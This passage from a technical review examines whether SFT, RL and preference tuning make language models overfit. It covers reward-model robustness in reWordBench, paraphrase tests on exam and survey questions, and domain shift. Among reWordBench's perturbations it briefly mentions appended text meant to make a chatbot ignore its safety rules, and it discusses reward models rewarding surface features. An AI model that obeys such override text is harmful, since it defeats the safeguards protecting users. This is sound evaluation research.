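It also does not fully explain why more data should help. A larger sample of answers contains more examples of a rare method, but on average the method's share stays the same.

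### Matching the amount and source of the data

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, such as science, planning and common sense. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they varied who wrote the answers and how many there were. RL had used eight answers per problem, so the larger SFT sets contained about 138,000 answers, including some 98,600 with a wrong final result.

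| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL, but SFT's lead of 0.6 points is only about one standard error, so the two are better described as equal. With a second base model, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

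The source of the answers mattered more than their number. With answers from the stronger model, using the full set instead of one answer per problem added less than two points. In the best mixtures, 90% of the answers for Qwen2.5 and half of those for the second base model came from a model already trained with RL. In effect, SFT copied part of the result of RL. This fits the explanation that training on text close to a model's own output does less damage.

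Training on wrong answers did no measurable harm. When the researchers replaced about 10,000 of them with new correct answers, the average score changed from 43.7 to 43.4. Two language models judged that most of the wrong answers contained largely correct steps. Training repeatedly on a smaller set of answers, with the same total computation, gave lower scores, so the variety of answers seems to have mattered.

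Hou and colleagues tested whether rare methods were responsible by removing answers that used them. On one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the model's uses of rare methods then fell from 550 to 455, and the number of those uses that were in correct answers fell from 108 to 40. The researchers did not report how much the overall score changed, so it is unclear how much the rare methods contributed.

Part of the gap between SFT and RL may come from the format of the answers. After SFT on single answers from the stronger model, Qwen2.5 scored only 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give about 10%. The scoring program probably often could not parse the model's answers. The training prompts had all asked for the final answer in a box, and the model may have kept boxing its answers when the test expected another format.

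Without MMLU-Pro and the closely related MMLU-Pro+, RL averages 44.7 and the best mixture with one answer per problem averages 44.5. Most of RL's original 3.7-point lead over that mixture therefore came from these two tests.

### How much of the failure is due to SFT itself

In the Sokoban experiment, models trained on bare answers failed completely when the moves were renamed. Varying the training prompts restored about 90% of their success without any change to the loss. A search program had produced the answers, so the improvement did not depend on RL either. The uniform prompts caused this failure, and SFT can teach a model to follow a changing rule if the rule changes in training.

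The training method matters even when prompts are uniform. Chu and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same fixed rule with either RL or further SFT, and only the SFT made it worse. But SFT has little or no disadvantage when it uses worked reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports that, after SFT on reasoning with fixed prompts, Qwen solved an average of 58% of Sokoban puzzles with renamed moves, compared with 67% after RL. When face cards counted as 5 or 7, either model solved 90% to 93% of problems after SFT on reasoning and 80% to 87% after RL. However, an RL-trained model had written the reasoning, so these figures don't show how well SFT would work with worked solutions from another source.

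Fixed wording also can't explain all the results in the original study. In another experiment, Chu and colleagues kept the rules the same but trained the model on images of black cards and tested it on red ones. SFT lowered its success rate on the red cards from 23.6% to 13.7%, while RL raised it to 41.2%. Neither of the later papers tested models with images. The result may reflect a more general difficulty with the task, because the model also learned the image version of the card game poorly from SFT under the training rule, and ten further runs with different settings did not fix this.

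These results don't show that RLHF generalises better than SFT, although Lambert cites the study by Chu and colleagues to support that claim. In the card game, a program gives the full reward to any correctly formatted answer with a legal formula that equals 24. RLHF, by contrast, uses a learned reward model, which can give extra reward for length, lists or confidence. A policy can learn to depend on those features just as it can learn to depend on a fixed prompt.

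## Tests with reworded inputs and new domains

The researchers chose the training prompts in the Sokoban experiments. Outsiders who can't do this can still reword a test without changing its meaning and see whether the model's score falls. They can also fine-tune a model on one subject and test it on another.

Tests with reworded inputs and tests in new domains have both found large drops in performance, but the cause is often unclear. A model may depend on wording it learned in fine-tuning. It may also have seen the original test questions during pretraining (leakage), or the rewording may have changed what the questions mean.

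### Measuring the gap

Suppose a model answers n questions in their original wording and again after rewording. For question i, oᵢ is 1 if the original version gets a right answer and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the same for the reworded version. The gap is

Δ = (1/n) × Σᵢ (oᵢ − pᵢ)

For example, a model might get eight of ten questions right in the original wording and six after rewording. If it lost three right answers and gained one, Δ is (3 − 1)/10, or 20 percentage points. Because both wordings use the same ten questions, the difference can't be due to one set having harder questions, as it might be if the reworded versions came from ten other questions.

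The pairs also show how many answers changed, which determines how precise the gap is. If the model loses b right answers and gains c, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

A 6-point fall in accuracy on 299 questions is a net loss of 18 correct answers. If 24 answers changed from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, the standard error is 1.8 points and the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If those counts were 59 and 41, the standard error would be 3.3 points and the same fall could well be due to chance.

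### Reward models and reworded answers

RewardBench, the standard test for reward models, consists of prompts with one good and one bad answer each. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered these items in 28 ways and counted how often ten leading reward models still scored the good answer higher. Most of the changes affect both answers equally, so even a change that makes the style worse should not reverse their order. The changes are of three kinds:

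- Nine follow a fixed template, such as adding spaces around punctuation marks or writing the prompt in a simple cipher.
- Ten imitate the noise of everyday use, such as typos, paraphrases by a language model, or errors from converting text to speech and back.
- Nine apply to one subject only. Some rename the variables in a piece of code, for example, and others add a text meant to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules.

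The table shows how often, in per cent, four of the reward models chose the good answer before and after some of these changes. The starting figures differ because each change applies to a different part of the test.

| Change | Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork Gemma 2 27B | Skywork Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 85 → 82 | 93 → 92 |
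| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Format of mathematics answers swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| Code labelled "bad" or "good" | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

The mathematics result is the most relevant to overfitting. In RewardBench, every good mathematics answer puts its final result in a box, and every bad one puts it under the heading "Answer". This is the same two-by-two design, except that nobody planted the correlation between format and quality on purpose. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell by about 10 points on average across the ten models. Good answers scored lower than before, and bad ones scored higher. Wu and colleagues conclude that the reward models overfit to the answer formats. They did not look for the two formats in the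 models' training data, so the preference for boxes could also come from pretraining.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence. The researchers added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one, and all ten models lost 35 to 86 points. The comments don't affect how the programs run, but a reader could reasonably take them for a reviewer's verdict. When both programs had the comment "bad", three of the four models in the table lost at most 2 points.

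Accuracy sometimes rose. The reward model QRM chose the good answer in 71% of the original pairs, and in 83% after the researchers appended phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompt and both answers. An improvement like this also shows that a model responds to irrelevant text. Averaging over many changes would partly hide this sensitivity, because rises and falls cancel out.

Seven of the ten reward models give each answer a score. The model that was the most accurate of these seven before the changes lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who picks a reward model by its RewardBench score may therefore not get the one that works best on other text.

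### Training reward models to score paraphrases alike

To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues added a term to its training loss:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, s is the score from the labelled data, and y′ is a paraphrase of y. The second term, with weight α = 10, penalises the model for scoring the answer and its paraphrase differently. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench before and after the changes in wording, averaged over all applicable changes.

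| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Harder chat questions | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

Wu and colleagues report that on the harder chat questions, the penalty roughly halved the gap between scores on the original and altered versions, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But the score on the original questions fell by 4.2 points while the score on the altered ones rose by 3.6, so more than half of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the original questions. On the safety questions, the penalty lowered both scores.

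On the harder chat questions, the penalty hardly changed the fall caused by paraphrases (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), even though the model had trained on paraphrases. It reduced the fall caused by the other changes from 17.1 to 8.9 points. The model seems to have become less sensitive to its input in general instead of learning to ignore paraphrases.

This experiment comes close to the third test (whether editing the data changes the feature), because both reward models started from the same SFT model and differed only in their reward training. It shows that reward training can reduce sensitivity to wording, but not that ordinary reward training creates this sensitivity, which the SFT model may already have had.

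The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model. Another model, Llama 3 70B, preferred the more robust reward model's picks in up to 59% of comparisons. When the researchers controlled for length by comparing only pairs that differed by at most three tokens, the rates were 58% and 57% on two sets of prompts. A third comparison, in which the language model had trained on the chosen answers, gave 52%. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 pairs, so the 52% cannot be distinguished from chance. Llama 3 70B had also written the paraphrases used in training, so a human judge would have been a more independent check.

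### Reworded exam questions

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, applied the same idea to question answering. The study used two instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters each and ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions with an easy and a harder part. One model reworded the questions, leaving the answer options unchanged, and the other answered them. The models then swapped roles.

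| Model that answers | Questions | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | ARC, easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | ARC, harder | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | ARC, easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | ARC, harder | 75% | 69% |

Some answers changed from wrong to right, but more changed from right to wrong. Navarro Carranza doesn't give the counts, so one can't calculate the standard errors. Still, all four scores fell, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

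The quality of the paraphrases is a bigger problem. A program accepted any rewording that was long enough and differed from the original, without checking that the meaning was the same. Navarro Carranza read some of the accepted versions and found that the models had sometimes added or left out information. If a question has lost a detail needed to answer it, a wrong answer is not evidence of overfitting. However, when a rewording failed the checks three times, the original question was used instead, which makes the measured gap smaller.

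Even if the paraphrases were perfect, the gap could come from leakage, because a model that has memorised a question from a public test may fail to recognise it when it is reworded. Navarro Carranza raises this possibility but did not search the models' training data for the questions.

The possible causes should have different effects, so a larger study could separate them. Faulty paraphrases should mislead people as well as models. If test questions leaked into the pretraining data, the base model should be affected as much as its tuned version, and only on those questions. If fine-tuning is the cause, the tuned model's score should drop more than the base model's on the same paraphrases. Navarro Carranza tested no base models, so his results can't show whether fine-tuning contributed.

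### Reworded answer options

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* that models can be sensitive to wording even without fine-tuning. They studied a common multiple-choice test for base models, in which a program calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and counts the most probable one as the answer. The score therefore depends on how likely the model is to produce the option's exact words.

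In one question about minerals, the right answer was "Talc is softer than diamonds". A model with a billion parameters gave this sentence a log-probability of −18.5 and chose "Diamonds have sharp edges", at −16.2. The paraphrase "Diamond is harder than talc" got −10.5, about 3,000 times as probable as the original wording, and would have scored well above the answer the model chose.

The researchers then trained models from scratch to separate the effect of wording from that of knowledge. They trained one on English web text and another on text from the same collection that a program had translated into Spanish and back into English to change the wording but keep the content. On the easy ARC questions, the first model scored 72.3% and the second 70.0%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, they scored 44.5% and 40.1%.

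ParaEval, the method that Janeiro and colleagues propose, gives each option up to five paraphrases and counts only the most probable version:

score of option i = maximum over its wordings j of log P(wording j | question)

With this method, the two models scored 70.4% and 70.3% on ARC, and 41.5% and 42.7% on HellaSwag. Most of the original difference was therefore due to wording. Leakage could still explain part of it, since the second model would have seen any leaked questions only in reworded form.

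ParaEval can lower a score as well as raise it, because it also gives the wrong options a better chance. On the easy ARC questions, the first model gained 102 right answers and lost 149. In one of the lost questions, the model had correctly preferred "They slow down" to "They speed up", but with paraphrases it slightly preferred "Their speed increases" to "Their speed decreases". Its original choice apparently depended on the wording rather than on knowledge of the fact. A lower score after rewording can therefore show that the original score was too high, even if no questions had leaked and the model had not been fine-tuned.

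Janeiro and colleagues checked their paraphrases more carefully than Navarro Carranza did, but the sample was small, with two people judging 20 paraphrases in each language. Only one English paraphrase failed. The original question asked for two terms that describe weather, and the paraphrase turned the terms into whole clauses.

They also tested three larger base models and one larger instruction-tuned model, GPT-OSS 120B. When only the right answer had paraphrases, accuracy on the harder ARC questions rose by 6 to 7 points in the base models and by 9 points in GPT-OSS. The larger gain might mean that tuning makes a model more dependent on exact wording, or it might reflect GPT-OSS's lower starting score (57% against about 66%), which left it more room to improve. The researchers did not compare GPT-OSS with its own base model.

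### Survey questions before and after tuning

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama 2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to their chat versions, which have been through instruction tuning and RLHF. The models answered questions from American opinion surveys. These questions have no right answers, so the test is whether a model's answers shift when the wording changes.

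The researchers made two kinds of changes to the questions. Some are known to influence people, such as asking whether the law should "forbid" something instead of "not allow" it, or reversing the order of the options. The others, typos and scrambled letters, have little effect on people. The researchers collected 50 answers per model for each version of a question and counted how many moved from one option to another.

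The typos affected the chat models more than the base models. In 29 settings, a typo had a significant effect on both the base model and its chat version, and the effect was larger for the chat version in 23 of them. On average, it was 81% larger. If both versions were equally likely to show the larger effect, the chat version would show it in 23 or more settings about once in 860 tries. The true odds are less extreme, because the settings share questions and models.

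This result clearly passes the second test, since the fine-tuned model shows more of the feature than the base model does. It also avoids both problems with the exam questions, because opinion questions have no right answer to remember and typos don't change their meaning.

But tuning can also make a model's answers less varied, which alone would make any shift look larger. The larger effect may therefore not come from greater attention to spelling. Suppose a base model picks one of two answers 60% of the time, and a typo lowers this to 52%. If tuning cubes the odds, as in the typicality bias example, the tuned model picks that answer 77% of the time without the typo and 56% with it. The shift grows from 8 points to 21, although the tuned model processes the typo in exactly the same way.

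Tjuatja and colleagues measured how uncertain the models were, and in seven of the nine models they tested, uncertainty was unrelated to the size of the shifts. However, they checked this for the changes that influence people, not for the typos, and they compared questions within each model rather than comparing a base model with its chat version.

The changes that influence people, however, usually shifted the base models more than the chat models, especially when the wording of the question changed. Tuning therefore made the Llama 2 models more sensitive to spelling but less sensitive to suggestive phrasing, so these results don't show that it made them more sensitive to wording in general.

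The researchers also tested Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B with instruction tuning but no RLHF, and saw no clear effect. This suggests RLHF explains the difference, but Solar's developers used different instruction data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The models are also several generations old.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

A change of domain is a larger test than a change of wording, because the subject, style and readers' expectations may all change together. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* that earlier studies, such as Kirk and colleagues' analysis of RLHF with PPO, mostly covered one tuning method. Their own study compares five preference-tuning methods (DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO) and SFT alone. ORPO combines imitation of the preferred answer with a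 penalty on the rejected one in a single step.

They trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, on one domain and tested them on that domain and another:

- summaries of informal Reddit posts, then of news articles
- answers to questions about engineering, then about cooking, both from Reddit forums
- safe replies to requests about cybercrime, then about violence

For the summaries and the forum questions, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each output with a human-written text. The gap is the win rate on the training domain minus the win rate on the new domain. The table shows the results for Llama's summaries when all the training data came from Reddit.

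| Training | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

A gap of 30 points after KTO looks like serious overfitting to Reddit. But the base model already had a gap of 29 points, so nearly all of it was there before tuning. The part that tuning added is

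change in gap = gain on the training domain − gain on the new domain

For SFT followed by KTO, the difference is 36.1 − 35.1, or only 1 point. GRPO even improved summaries of news more than summaries of Reddit posts. None of these methods made Llama's news summaries worse than the base model's, though ORPO added nothing to the gain from SFT.

The gap between domains can also grow while a model improves on both. The OLMo base model won 41.8% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 39.1% on news. After SFT on both domains and DPO on Reddit preferences, it won 87.8% and 66.9%. The gap rose from 2.6 to 20.9 points, even though the win rate on news rose by almost 28 points. A developer who chose the model with the smallest gap would therefore have rejected the fine-tuned model.

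The results on forum questions are closer to a real failure to generalise. After SFT and DPO on engineering alone, the share of comparisons Llama won rose from 54.6% to 64.0% on engineering but only from 61.4% to 62.0% on cooking, even though both sets of questions have the same format. The same training slightly lowered both of OLMo's win rates, so there was no gain to transfer.

The win rates don't show what Llama learned from the engineering answers. It may have learned surface features that engineers on Reddit like, or useful engineering knowledge that doesn't help with cooking. Distinguishing the two would require measuring surface features in both domains, as Park and colleagues did when they found that DPO's length bias appeared mainly outside its training data.

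### Adapting to the new domain with a teacher's answers

Karouzos and colleagues also tested ways to close the gap when the new domain has no human preferences. Adding news summaries to the SFT data raised Llama's win rate on news from 36.1% to 57.3%. Pseudo-labelling raised it much further. In this method, a larger model answers each prompt from the new domain, and its answer is always labelled as better than the original human-written one. SFT on the larger model's summaries alone gave Llama a win rate of 83.4% on news, the best result for that task.

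The test may overstate how well this method works. In the training data, the larger model's summaries count as better than the human ones, and the judge, also a language model, then compares Llama's summaries with human ones. If the judge favors the larger model's style, a model could score well by copying it. On the forum questions, Karouzos and colleagues found that the judge agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (69% to 77%). They did not report such a check for the summaries.

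The safety scores have a similar weakness. With pseudo-labels and KTO, 95.5% of Llama's replies to requests about violence passed an automatic filter, up from 32.9% for the base model. The filter only checks whether a reply is unsafe, so a model that refused every request would also pass.

Pseudo-labelling closed most of the gap between domains, but it also made the models' outputs less varied. The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and compared their wording, meaning and logical consistency. They report that models trained on pseudo-labels suffered from mode collapse, producing nearly the same output repeatedly. Pseudo-labelling thus replaced one narrow set of training answers with another, written by a single model.
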